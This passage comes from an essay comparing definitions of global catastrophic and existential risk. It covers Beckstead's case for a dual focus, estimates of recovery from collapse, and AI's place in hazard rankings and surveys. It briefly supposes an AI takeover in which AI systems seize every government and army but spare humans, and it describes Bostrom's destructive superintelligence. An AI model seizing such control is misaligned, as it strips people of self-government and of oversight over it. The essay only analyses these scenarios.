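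Some definitions fall outside these families. *For the Good of the Globe* follows the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which defines a global catastrophic biological risk partly by whether governments and companies could together control the disaster. A virus that qualifies today might not in 20 years if drug companies learn to make vaccines much faster. Baum, on a personal website, counts events that could significantly harm or even destroy human civilisation worldwide, and gives no number.

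### Six events

To show how the definitions differ, the table applies the 2008 markers, the 2016 threshold, Open Philanthropy's 2014 wording and Bostrom's formal definition of existential risk to particular events. Its entries for the two historical events rely on hindsight.

| Event | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion | A tenth of the population, or comparable | Worse long-term trajectory | Existential catastrophe |
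|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza | Yes | No | No | No |
| Black Death | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Nuclear war that kills a billion people | Yes | Yes | Quite possibly | Only if civilisation never properly recovers |
| Permanent world dictatorship without mass death | Only through economic damage | Only as a "comparable impact" | Yes | Yes |
| AI takeover that spares humans | Only through economic damage | Only as a "comparable impact" | Yes, if the future is worse for it | Yes, if most of humanity's potential is lost |
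| Extinction by asteroid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Beckstead thinks that neither the 1918 influenza nor the Black Death seems to have endangered the progress of civilisation, but someone judging beforehand might have reached a different answer. A European in 1348 couldn't have known how many people would survive or what they would rebuild. Beckstead adds that the Black Death came before the unusually rapid progress of recent centuries, so there was less progress for it to interrupt.

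A permanent dictatorship clearly fits the 2008 volume's loose definition of a global catastrophe, but it might not meet the larger marker. The editors name worldwide tyranny as a possible global catastrophe, and the economist Bryan Caplan contributed a chapter on totalitarian governments that might never fall. If such a regime came to power without bloodshed, it could meet the larger marker only by making people poorer. World output now exceeds $100 trillion a year, so a fall of only a tenth would be enough. A regime that kept the economy growing would not meet the marker.

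Existential risks are a subset of global catastrophic risks on the editors' grid, but not if the minimum is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, as it is for Baum. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives another example, in which evolutionary processes gradually and irreversibly wear away everything of value. This could happen without unusually many people dying in any one year.

An AI takeover that spares humans is even harder to classify. Suppose AI systems gain control of every government and army, keep people healthy and comfortable, and never let them decide anything important again. Nobody has died and economic output may have risen, so someone who counts only deaths and economic losses would see no catastrophe. Under the other two definitions, whether this is a catastrophe depends on how good the future is compared with the one people might have made for themselves. Someone who thinks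 a good future depends largely on self-government will call this takeover an existential catastrophe, while someone who cares only about comfort may not.

All four definitions cover human extinction by asteroid, though Bostrom's is slightly open to dispute because it concerns intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include a species that evolved after humans. The 2008 volume's editors point out that another intelligent species would have roughly a billion years to evolve, but that nothing guarantees it would, so the expected loss would still be enormous.

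### How much of the rivalry is verbal

The 2008 volume's definition of "global catastrophic risk" is far wider than "existential risk". It includes the 1918 influenza, two world wars and arguably Covid-19, none of which ended or crippled humanity's future. The definition in Open Philanthropy's overview is much narrower, and applying it to the six events gives results close to those from Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Open Philanthropy therefore uses the 2008 volume's term for a concept close to Bostrom's.

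Open Philanthropy probably did not think of existential risk as a rival subject. Its overview quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk, including Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars, to show that global catastrophic risks deserve attention. It also lists MIRI and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk among the groups working on global catastrophic risks in general.

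Its staff also knew from interviews with two specialists in late 2013 that usage varied widely. Baum told them that many people used "global catastrophic risk" much as Bostrom used "existential risk", but that others included events like the Second World War, which did great damage without much effect on humanity's long-term development. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, said that some people even applied the term to financial crises.

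Open Philanthropy's definition and Bostrom's still differ somewhat. If a disaster cut the growth of average income from 2% a year to 0.5%, people would be about 1.6 times as rich after a century as at the start, instead of about 7 times. This looks like the dramatic slowdown that Open Philanthropy gives as its mildest example. If growth then picked up and civilisation eventually got as far as it would have without the disaster, Bostrom would regard the century of slow growth as a very short delay. Open Philanthropy's definition would still apply only if the disaster had changed the "very long-term trajectory", and the wording doesn't make clear whether a temporary slowdown counts as such a change.

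Academic usage is no more consistent. *The existential risk space of climate change* (2022) notes that "existential risk" can mean either a subset of global catastrophic risk or the same thing. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* (2025) reserves "catastrophic" for events with irreversible outcomes and sorts global catastrophic risks using Ord's classification of existential catastrophes. Beckstead found that some professionals separated the terms, using "global catastrophic risk" for disasters that kill a large part of humanity but not everyone, and "existential risk" mainly for extinction.

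Differences in how people use the two terms can cause misunderstandings. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a global catastrophe this century and a 2% chance of an existential one. If existential catastrophes are a subset of global ones, the chance of at least one is 10%. If the two categories don't overlap, it may be as high as 12%. If the terms are synonyms, the two estimates contradict each other.

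Beckstead avoided both terms and instead classified disasters by whether they kill hundreds of millions of people or everyone. One reason was that usage varied. The other was that the formal definitions depend on a disaster's long-term consequences, which are very hard to predict. Under Bostrom's definition, for example, whether a pandemic that kills a billion people is an existential risk depends on how likely the survivors are to recover. Two people can accept that definition and still disagree about the pandemic because they disagree about the chances of recovery, a factual question that changing the terms wouldn't settle.

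### Do the labels encourage bad thinking?

Arepo makes a more general complaint about both labels. Categories such as "global catastrophe" and "existential catastrophe" began as rough guides, but people who use them every day may start to treat the boundaries as real, and ask which side of a line an event falls on when they should be estimating how much expected value it would destroy. The 2016 threshold separates a disaster that kills 9% of the world's population from one that kills 11%, yet the chance of lasting harm to civilisation is probably almost the same in both cases.

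Arepo thinks the term "global catastrophe" also suggests that the number of immediate deaths is a good guide to long-term harm. This is very plausible for extinction but less obvious for smaller disasters, and Arepo objects that focusing on catastrophes builds in the assumption before anyone has argued for it. An event that kills few people but starts an arms race, for example, might do more lasting damage than one that kills millions. Arepo also suggests a model in which even a setback like the 2008 financial crisis slightly raises the chance that humanity will die out early.

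Arepo objects to the sharp line that the concept of existential catastrophe draws between states from which humanity can recover and states from which it can't. A collapse that leaves a 30% chance of recovery and one that leaves a 60% chance are both partly recoverable, and a donor deciding which to prevent still needs to know those chances. "Recovery" is also vague. Some writers mean the return of industry, others the return of present-day technology, and others the ability to settle space. Arepo prefers to ask how likely civilisation would be to reach the stars. This is more precise, but it assumes that a much larger population spread across space would be much better, a view that Arepo openly favours and many people reject.

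MacAskill and Assadi deny that nearly all likely futures are either very good or close to worthless. They point out that different groups may divide up the future's resources. If one group used half of them superbly and another wasted the rest, the future would be about half as good as it could have been, neither a clear success nor a clear catastrophe. They also argue that the all-or-nothing view fails once people allow for uncertainty about morality and the facts.

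*Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, makes a related argument that abstract and ambiguous definitions often hide moral and empirical assumptions, which can distort the ranking of risks and the policies that researchers recommend. While Arepo wants terms that make expected-value calculations easier, *Democratising Risk* calls for more varied approaches and democratic deliberation. It would also separate the study of catastrophe and extinction from the ethics of whether humanity should continue.

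Bostrom and Cirkovic declined to draw a sharp line, so the complaint about sharp lines is not entirely fair to them. Later readers treated their markers as more exact than they were. Exact thresholds are also useful to people who forecast or insure against disasters, who need a figure that someone can check afterwards. "A tenth of the population" is much easier to check than "a worse trajectory". The danger is that a donor will treat a figure chosen for convenience as the point at which a disaster begins to matter.

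Arepo accepts categories for things that differ in kind, such as plants and animals, but not for things that differ mainly in size, such as mountains and hills. By that test, a line at 10 million deaths or at a tenth of humanity is a matter of convenience. Extinction has a much better claim to its own category, because it leaves no survivors who could recover. But treating it separately calls for care, because, as Yudkowsky observed in his chapter of the 2008 volume, the idea of extinction seems to put people into a different way of thinking. Someone who would never hurt a child may say that perhaps the human species doesn't deserve to survive.

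## Does caring about the far future mean concentrating on extinction?

Many longtermists have concluded that they should work almost exclusively against human extinction. In August 2015 Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, reduced their reasoning to two premises:

- (a) What happens in the very long term matters so much that it outweighs everything else.
- (b) Humanity would eventually recover from any catastrophe that left survivors, and its distant future would be about as good as before.

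If both premises are true, a pandemic that killed 2 billion people would do almost no lasting damage, and anyone who cares mainly about the far future should concentrate on disasters that might kill everyone. Beckstead associated this view with the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and some effective altruists.

Beckstead granted (a) and denied (b), so the dispute is mostly about the facts of recovery. He called a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people a "level 1 event" and one that causes extinction a "level 2 event". He recommended a "dual focus", a strategy that works against both.

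A common defence of (b) is that people are hard to wipe out. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI whom Beckstead quotes, argued that humans are adaptable and that enough of them could survive most disasters in bunkers stocked with food, water and medicine. This is a good reason to expect the species to survive. But (b) also requires the survivors to rebuild something like laboratories, courts and parliaments, and the argument gives less reason to expect that.

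### Beckstead's case for a dual focus

Like Karnofsky, Beckstead thinks most hazards are much more likely to kill many people than to kill everyone. Beckstead applies this even to engineered pandemics, as well as to nuclear war between the United States and Russia, climate change, and geoengineering (deliberate interference with the climate) that goes wrong, with AI as a possible exception. Most people who favour concentrating on extinction would probably accept these comparisons, so the argument depends mainly on what happens after a level 1 event.

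Science, technology and living standards have improved faster in the last few centuries than in any earlier period, and Beckstead also counts the spread of democracy, the abolition of slavery and the decline of violence as progress. Nobody knows exactly why all this happened. Most of the research Beckstead found is about why the Industrial Revolution began in Europe and not in Asia, and much less is about why it happened at all.

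Beckstead put that question to several historians and economists, who disagreed. David Christian, who studies history on the largest scales, thought that a species able to pass on large amounts of knowledge would almost inevitably learn to use fossil fuels. He pointed out that Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific had little contact for most of history, yet developed along similar lines at different speeds. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought that industry depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe, in which people valued experiments, questioned authority and looked for practical uses for their discoveries. He thought that without this culture, no country would ever have built computers or nuclear reactors, or developed antibiotics. Survivors would probably get back to industry eventually if Christian is right, but they might not if Mokyr is.

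There is almost no precedent for a level 1 event in the modern world, so history is little help in predicting its long-term effects. Beckstead compares humanity to someone who is looking after a sapling but knows very little about trees. If a storm tore off 40% of its branches, the owner might hope that the sapling would still become a great redwood, but could hardly be confident.

Beckstead also describes how a level 1 event might do permanent harm. Science relies on experienced researchers who pass on skills that books don't teach well, on students able to learn from them, and on institutions that pay for the work. Only a few parts of the world are strong in all of these. If a disaster hit those places hardest, science might stall for decades or lose the culture that sustains it. During a long stall, people might use up their fossil fuels before finding substitutes, or a further disaster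 might kill everyone left. Beckstead notes that survivors could still use and copy dangerous technology even if they could no longer invent anything.

Other mechanisms would operate even if technology recovered completely. Authoritarian governments might gain power at the expense of open societies, and a culture hostile to tolerance and equality might spread worldwide and last. War between states might become common again. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme during the Cold War, and a similar programme with better technology might cause a level 2 event. People in a poorer and more violent world might also make worse decisions about technologies where mistakes cannot be undone.

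Beckstead calls some of these scenarios very speculative, and none comes with a probability. The argument from ignorance shows that nobody should be certain of recovery, but not whether the chance of failure is 30% or 0.3%. Beckstead guesses only that recovery is "significantly more likely than not".

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, criticise the concentration on extinction for a different reason. They think researchers look too much for single events that could kill everyone directly, when several lesser problems might combine to produce the same result more slowly. They treat existential risk as the product of a hazard and a society's vulnerability and exposure to it. A society that distrusts its health authorities, for instance, is more vulnerable to any pandemic, whether the virus could kill a tenth of humanity or all of it. Reducing that vulnerability helps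 in both cases, which supports a dual focus. But they say only that the indirect paths are potentially more likely, and don't estimate by how much.

### The break-even point

How unlikely must recovery be for level 1 events to matter as much as extinction? Let p₁ be the chance of a level 1 event over some period, and p₂ the chance of extinction. Let r be the non-recovery probability, the chance that civilisation never regains its long-run potential after a level 1 event. (The chance of recovery, on which Parfit's comparison of the two wars depends, is then 1 − r.)

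Assume for simplicity that extinction and non-recovery both destroy the whole value of the future, and that a civilisation that recovers loses nothing. The long-term risk from level 1 events is then p₁ × r, and the long-term risk from extinction is p₂. The two are equal when

r = p₂ / p₁.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of a level 1 event this century is 10% and the chance of extinction is 0.5%. The break-even value of r is then 0.5 / 10, or 5%, so the two threats to the distant future are equally great if survivors have a 95% chance of recovering. The table varies these numbers.

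| Case (all figures invented) | p₁ | p₂ | r | Long-term risk from level 1 events | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.5%, equal to extinction | 5% |
| Recovery is less likely | 10% | 0.5% | 20% | 2%, four times extinction | 5% |
| Recovery is more likely | 10% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.1%, a fifth of extinction | 5% |
| Extinction is more likely | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0.5%, a tenth of extinction | 50% |
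| Extinction is much less likely | 10% | 0.01% | 5% | 0.5%, fifty times extinction | 0.1% |

Beckstead concludes that the two threats are in the same rough "ballpark". This is a modest claim, because if it means that neither is more than ten times the other, it holds in the starting example for any r from 0.5% to 50%. If extinction is as likely as in the fourth row, r must be at least 5% for the claim to hold. For a hazard that is very unlikely to kill everyone, such as a geomagnetic storm (a solar disturbance that can damage power grids), almost any doubt about recovery makes the level 1 event the greater worry.

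People who reject (a) may reach a similar conclusion more directly. If they care only about deaths among people now alive, and a typical level 1 event would kill 500 million, the starting example gives 50 million expected deaths from level 1 events (10% of 500 million) and 40 million from extinction (0.5% of 8 billion). Beckstead set such arguments aside, though the essay mentions uncertainty about (a) as another reason for a dual focus. A further reason is that public support is easier to win for work on the likelier disasters.

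### Could a catastrophe do some good?

The formula treats a level 1 event as harmful or, at best, neutral for the distant future. Some people told Beckstead that such an event might help, because the survivors of a terrible disaster would take it as a warning and prepare better for the next one.

Beckstead doubts that people learn such general lessons. They often cite the 1918 influenza as a reason to prepare for pandemics, but it did little to make anyone more careful about nuclear weapons. Soeren Mindermann, commenting on the essay, replied that the influenza was not a failure of international cooperation, and that a disaster caused by such a failure might teach people to cooperate. Beckstead answered that many devastating wars presumably involved such failures, but those wars don't seem to have made countries much better at cooperating on climate change.

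The good a warning could do is also limited. In the starting example the chance of extinction is 0.5%, so even a warning that removed that danger entirely would raise humanity's chances by only half a percentage point. With r at 5%, the disaster that served as the warning would have lowered them by ten times as much. Warning shots could do more good than harm only if the later danger was much greater, or if recovery was almost certain.

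Mindermann also suggested that if a setback hit technology harder than social institutions, people might be wiser by the time they could again build the most dangerous machines. Beckstead saw no reason to expect technology to suffer more than institutions, since a catastrophe could damage whatever had produced both kinds of progress. Others told Beckstead that modern progress is bad on balance because it has harmed the environment, animals and traditional cultures. Beckstead disagreed, and thought that in any case there were much less harmful ways to correct its faults than letting hundreds of millions of people die.

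The Black Death is the best historical evidence that a disaster can have good effects. Another commenter, Colin Rust, pointed out that historians usually credit it with helping the survivors in Western Europe, where labour became scarce, wages rose and serfdom declined. Beckstead repeated that the plague came before modern progress, so it is weak evidence of what a similar disaster would do today. Rust agreed, and had not meant the example as a rebuttal.

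The plague's benefits may also have been short-lived. In a draft on recovery from collapse, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez cites the economic historian Gregory Clark, who found that incomes returned to their earlier trend within about a century. Rodriguez also notes an objection to the idea that the plague led to the Industrial Revolution: the plague struck many European countries, but Britain industrialised before the others.

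Rust thought the First World War was a more worrying example. It fell well short of level 1, yet it killed many scientists, including the physicist Henry Moseley, and arguably helped cause the influenza pandemic and the Second World War. If crises tend to cluster like this, estimating each danger separately will make r look too low, because survivors of one disaster will be more likely than usual to face another.

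### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, who also commented on the essay, agreed with most of it, including the claim that the two kinds of threat are often comparable. But he pointed out that the size of a threat doesn't determine how much good the next donation can do against it. Governments and other institutions mostly give no extra priority to extinction, however much it matters in the long run. Some of the worst possibilities, such as nuclear winter and the most extreme climate change, had almost no scientific literature. A donor might therefore find better opportunities in these neglected areas.

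Suppose extinction and level 1 events pose equal threats, at 0.5% each. If another $10 million would remove a hundredth of the extinction risk but only a thousandth of the risk from level 1 events, spending it on preventing extinction would do ten times as much good.

Beckstead replied that arguments for concentrating on extinction had mostly appealed to its importance, not its neglect. He then checked whether the extinction-level part of each hazard was more neglected than the rest, and found that it usually was not. Engineered pandemics received very little attention, whether or not they threatened extinction. Nobody discussed natural pandemics that might kill everyone, but this seemed reasonable because they are so improbable. Nuclear winter supported Shulman's argument better, since people studied it less than other aspects of nuclear weapons. Even so, the main way to prevent it was to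 prevent a war between the United States and Russia, which many governments and philanthropists were already working on.

Shelters, which might save enough people to repopulate the world, seemed to fit Shulman's point best. Beckstead had studied them earlier and found limited scope for improving humanity's chances. Shulman accepted most of this and agreed that neglect was only one of several factors.

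The exchange leaves Shulman's distinction intact. Beckstead didn't deny that a donor should consider what the next dollar would achieve. He argued only that, in 2015, this rarely favoured work on extinction. Whether it does depends on who is funding what, so the answer may change from year to year even if nobody changes their mind about r.

### Estimates of recovery

Later research has tried to estimate how likely humanity would be to recover from a collapse. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, Rodriguez may have spent more time on the problem than anyone else. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, employed Rodriguez by then. Rodriguez asked whether a collapse would lead to extinction within a generation or so, and whether the survivors would ever regain modern technology.

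On extinction, Rodriguez considered disasters of increasing severity:

- Half the world's people die, but buildings, roads and the climate are unharmed. Extinction is "exceedingly unlikely". Rodriguez expects essential services to keep running in at least some places, so civilisation might not collapse at all.
- 90% die, with widespread destruction and a nuclear winter. Extinction is "very unlikely". Survivors could live on stored food at first, then on fishing and whatever farming the climate allowed.
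- 99.99% die, which leaves 800,000 people. Extinction is "fairly unlikely", though Rodriguez is less sure about this.

Rodriguez estimates that the chance of extinction passes 50% somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. These numbers are so low partly because a few hundred people might be enough to repopulate the world, and partly because survivors would live in scattered groups. Suppose 8 million people are left, in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same odds for each, it rises to 45%, but Rodriguez thinks groups that large would each have a better than 1% chance of surviving.

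This calculation assumes that the groups live or die independently. A long winter or a persistent disease would affect many of them at once, which would make extinction more likely. Rodriguez also acknowledges that people cut off from their usual supplies often do badly. The men on Franklin's Arctic expedition were fit and well equipped, but they slowly died in a place where the Inuit had lived for thousands of years, because they didn't know how to hunt there. But 1 to 2 billion people today are probably subsistence farmers, and many of them already have the skills survivors would need.

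Rodriguez's work on regaining technology is much more tentative. It dates from 2019 and 2020, and Rodriguez later published it as an unfinished draft, warning that parts were probably quite wrong. Rodriguez considers survivors who have lost both farming and industry. Farming arose separately in several places once the climate became stable, so Rodriguez expects it to return quickly. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, and historians disagree about whether Rome or Song China came close to one. Rodriguez supposes that if history ran again, industry would follow farming after about 10,000 years, or about 90,000 on a pessimistic view.

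The survivors would have advantages that early farmers lacked, such as books, scrap metal and machines to take apart. Rodriguez guesses that these, along with surviving institutions and values, would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster. Recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic view. Much of the speed-up, a factor of 5 to 10, comes from institutions and values, and Rodriguez calls that estimate very speculative.

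Survivors could go extinct from natural causes before they recovered. Rodriguez's results fit a simple model of which happens first. If recovery takes T years on average and the chance of natural extinction is h a year, recovery comes first with probability 1 / (1 + hT). With T at 30,000 years and h at 1 in 870,000, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, this probability is about 97%. Rodriguez's headline range is 97% to 99.99%, which puts r between 0.01% and 3%.

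The chance of recovery is much lower under other assumptions. If h is 1 in 14,000, a ceiling based only on the record of *Homo sapiens*, the chance on the pessimistic timetable is as low as 32%. If recovery also takes as long as it did the first time, about 300,000 years, the chance is 4.5%. Both cases are extreme, since they use the highest natural risk consistent with the evidence, and the second also assumes that survivors gain nothing from what people have already learned.

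Rodriguez has since become more pessimistic, mainly because of climate change. Severe warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

Florian Jehn, who reviews research on the collapse of societies, reached a similar timetable from different evidence in *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024). Jehn divides the transition from hunting and gathering to a modern economy into three stages. Establishing farming typically took about 2,000 years, developing complex pre-industrial states about 2,500, and industrialising about 500. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500.

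At Rodriguez's lower rate of natural extinction, a wait of 5,000 years would add only about 0.6% to r. But Jehn's timetable assumes that conditions are good and that each step happens. Jehn thinks survivors would probably return to a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years if the environment was in reasonable shape, but finds it "quite uncertain" whether they would get further. Industrialisation seems to have started only once, and people have already used much of the most accessible coal and metal. If Jehn's doubt is justified, r after a complete collapse could be far above Rodriguez's 3%.

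Haydn Belfield is more optimistic, and thinks it unlikely that a collapse would lead to extinction or that civilisation would fail to recover from one. That is the conclusion of Belfield's chapter on collapse and recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection of studies of past societies. Belfield summarised it in a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video about a chapter of MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future*. Belfield's view is not entirely independent support for Rodriguez, whose draft drew heavily on conversations with Belfield and received feedback from MacAskill.

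Rodriguez's headline figures for r give very different results in the earlier invented example, where p₁ is 10% and p₂ is 0.5%. If r is 3%, level 1 events pose a long-term risk of 0.3%, a little over half that of extinction, and Beckstead's claim easily holds. If r is 0.01%, they pose a risk of 0.001%, and extinction matters 500 times as much. So the optimistic research doesn't settle the argument, even if it is right.

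One adjustment lowers r and another raises it. Rodriguez's figures begin with a world that has lost farming and industry, and most level 1 events would be much less severe. If only one in ten led to such a collapse, a 3% chance of never recovering from collapse would add just 0.3% to r. But the estimates include only natural extinction during the wait for recovery. They leave out war, leftover weapons and lasting tyranny, and they count a civilisation as recovered once it has regained its technology, whatever its values. They therefore omit several of Beckstead's mechanisms, which can operate without a collapse. The upward adjustment could easily be the larger one, but no one has estimated it well.

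### What recovery leaves out

*Fruit picking as an existential risk*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects to treating recovery as the goal, because a civilisation that has regained today's technology also faces today's dangers again, perhaps with fewer resources. It compares resources to apples on a tree, where each civilisation picks the lowest ones and leaves the next with apples that are harder to reach.

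The essay counts humanity as successful if it eventually spreads to other stars and stays there. It then measures a catastrophe in "units of extinction", the share of humanity's chance of success that the catastrophe destroys. A war that reduced that chance from 50% to 40% would destroy a fifth of it, so it would count as 0.2 units. This number can replace r in the break-even formula, and has the advantage of including partial losses after recovery.

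Delay alone could do a lot of harm by this measure. Suppose an advanced civilisation has a 1% chance of collapse every year until it has settled other planets. If that takes 100 years, it has a 37% chance of avoiding collapse. If scarce fuel and metals stretch the period to 200 years, the chance falls to 13%.

The essay concludes that longtermists should treat lesser catastrophes as almost as urgent as extinction. One reader replied that this depends on numbers the argument doesn't supply, and that the apple tree illustrates how hard it is to recover more than how hard it is to flourish afterwards. The essay's author accepted the point about the tree, said that sensible modelling would be extremely hard, and offered a rough estimate. If the chance of a non-extinction catastrophe in the next 10 to 20 years is 20–35%, and such an event cuts the chance of success by a tenth, the expected loss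 equals that from a 2–3.5% chance of extinction. The estimate relies on a very high risk of disaster and a demanding idea of success, by which a civilisation that lived happily on Earth for another 600 million years would have failed.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025) argues in *Introducing Better Futures* that people should also ask how good the future will be if no catastrophe occurs, and that improving that future may matter about as much as preventing a catastrophe.

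In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) write the expected value of the future as roughly S × F. S ("Surviving") is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F ("Flourishing") is the expected value of the future if people avoid that loss. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill supposes that S is 80% and F is 10% of the value of the best feasible future, which makes the expected value 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points, while making the future as good as possible, with survival still at 80%, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

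With these figures, there is 36 times as much to gain from flourishing as from survival. MacAskill also thinks that fewer people work on flourishing, since longtermists have mostly concentrated on extinction. But the figures are illustrative, and the ratio depends mostly on F. If F were 60%, making survival certain would gain 12 points and perfecting the future would gain 32, less than three times as much.

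MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse suggest that F might be so low, even though survivors would have immense wealth and technology, because the value of a future may depend on many factors multiplied together. Doing badly on any one of them would then make the whole future much less valuable. If there were ten such factors and humanity achieved 80% on each, the future would be only about 11% as valuable as the best one.

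*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, an online reply, calls this model a major mistake because its factors can never fall below zero. People could create a future so full of suffering that it is worse than no future at all, and then raising the chance of survival would make the expected outcome worse. This objection weakens the model, but it hardly supports concentrating on survival, because if some futures are that bad, it matters even more which one people get.

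The reply also points out that there is no obvious limit to the number of factors one could multiply. With 200 factors at 80% each, the typical future would be worth about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ of the best, and work on flourishing would be vastly more important than work on survival even if it almost never succeeded. The reply argues that MacAskill understates this implication. Other readers may distrust the model because of it, since the conclusion depends so heavily on how many factors someone divides the good life into.

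A more practical objection is that nobody knows how to make the distant future better. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against the whole approach. People who stockpile vaccines or guard nuclear weapons have some idea of what they are achieving, but it is much harder to know which laws or values will still have an influence in a million years, or whether that influence will be good. MacAskill and Assadi's claim that institutions and values may become fixed in the coming century partly answers this objection, because early choices would then have lasting effects. If nothing becomes fixed, the effects of most attempts at improvement may fade.

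Shulman's distinction applies here too. The figure of 36 compares the benefits of solving two problems completely, and no donor can do either. If the same grant would solve a hundred times as large a share of the survival problem as of the flourishing problem, survival would still be the better choice, by a factor of nearly three.

Level 1 events don't belong wholly to one side of this division. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill lists preventing catastrophes short of extinction among the ways to improve the futures in which people survive, alongside work on AI rights, the governance of space and collective decision-making. A war might leave the chance of survival at 80% but bring worse governments to power, lowering F from 10% to 9%. The expected value of the future would then fall from 8% to 7.2%, as it would if F had stayed at 10% and the chance of survival had dropped to 72%.

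## Where AI ranks under each label

AI was a possible exception to Beckstead's case for a dual focus, because an AI disaster might be about as likely to kill everyone as to leave many survivors. If so, AI could rank near the bottom of a list of dangers ordered by the chance of a million deaths, and at the top of one ordered by the chance of extinction.

### The early lists

AI did not always come first even on lists of ways to go extinct. In 2002 Bostrom used the word "bang" for a fairly sudden disaster that wipes out intelligent life from Earth, and ranked eleven kinds of bang roughly from most to least probable:

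1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which people unknowingly live
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered disease
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology
7. Something unforeseen
8. A physics experiment that goes wrong
9. A natural disease
10. An asteroid or comet
11. Runaway global warming

The first entry refers to bacterium-sized machines that could copy themselves and eat the living world. The fourth refers to a machine far cleverer than any human, whose makers mistakenly give it a destructive goal. In Bostrom's example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills that person by turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator. Bostrom gave no probabilities for the entries and offered the order mainly as a starting point for discussion.

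AI was only one hazard among many in the 2008 volume, too. Yudkowsky wrote the one chapter on it, out of 22, which came between chapters on plagues and physics experiments. Its title, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", reflects his view that a powerful AI might protect people from other dangers as well as being one itself. He warns readers not to assume that such a machine would think like a person or share human motives. Asteroids and nuclear terrorism also had their own chapters, and nothing in the book's arrangement suggested that AI was more dangerous than they were.

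### The Oxford survey of 2008

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers to an informal survey about disasters that might happen before 2100, filled in by participants at the Future of Humanity Institute's conference in July 2008.

| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
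| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

AI ranks seventh of the eight hazards at a million deaths, joint fifth at a billion and joint first at extinction. Natural pandemics fall from second at a million deaths to seventh at extinction. The median participant thought it more likely than not that a natural pandemic would kill a million people by 2100, but put the chance that one would kill everyone at 1 in 2,000.

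The exact rankings mean little. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, and Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results with a grain of salt. They left out blank answers, but some respondents may have meant a blank as zero, which would make the medians too high. The rows also overlap, because "all wars" includes nuclear wars. Without the "all wars" row, AI moves up a place at the two lower thresholds and still shares first place at extinction. Climate change and asteroids weren't on the list, though some participants wrote them in.

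Subtracting a hazard's extinction risk from its risk of a billion deaths gives a rough figure for the risk of a disaster with survivors. Dividing the extinction risk by that figure gives the break-even, which is the chance of non-recovery at which survivable disasters threaten the distant future as much as extinction does. For engineered pandemics, subtracting the 2% for extinction from the 10% for a billion deaths leaves 8%, so the break-even is 2 / 8, or 25%. The same calculation gives about 11% for nuclear war and 1% for natural pandemics. AI has no break-even because both of its risks are 5%, which leaves nothing for disasters with survivors.

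Subtracting medians like this only illustrates the pattern, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. Perhaps nobody at the conference believed that an AI that killed a billion people was certain to kill everyone. AI was also not entirely unusual. Nanotechnology weapons, which people also imagined as self-spreading machines, have a break-even of 100%.

With these figures, even someone who cares only about the distant future needs to know the chance of recovery before ranking AI. If survivors of any disaster have the same chance *r* of never recovering, the total long-term risk from engineered pandemics is 2% + 8% × *r*, while AI's stays at 5%. AI therefore ranks above engineered pandemics if *r* is below 37.5%, and above nuclear war if *r* is below about 44%. Few people in this debate think recovery is that unlikely, so most longtermists would rank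 AI above both on the survey's numbers.

The participants disagreed on what advice to give policymakers about new technologies such as AI and nanotechnology. Some proposed not funding them, and others wanted crash programmes to make sure the technologies ended up in the right hands.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the comparison much more carefully in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people answered dozens of forecasting questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Roughly half were experts, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over two years or less. Participants worked first alone and then in teams, wrote down their reasons, and could win prizes for persuading others.

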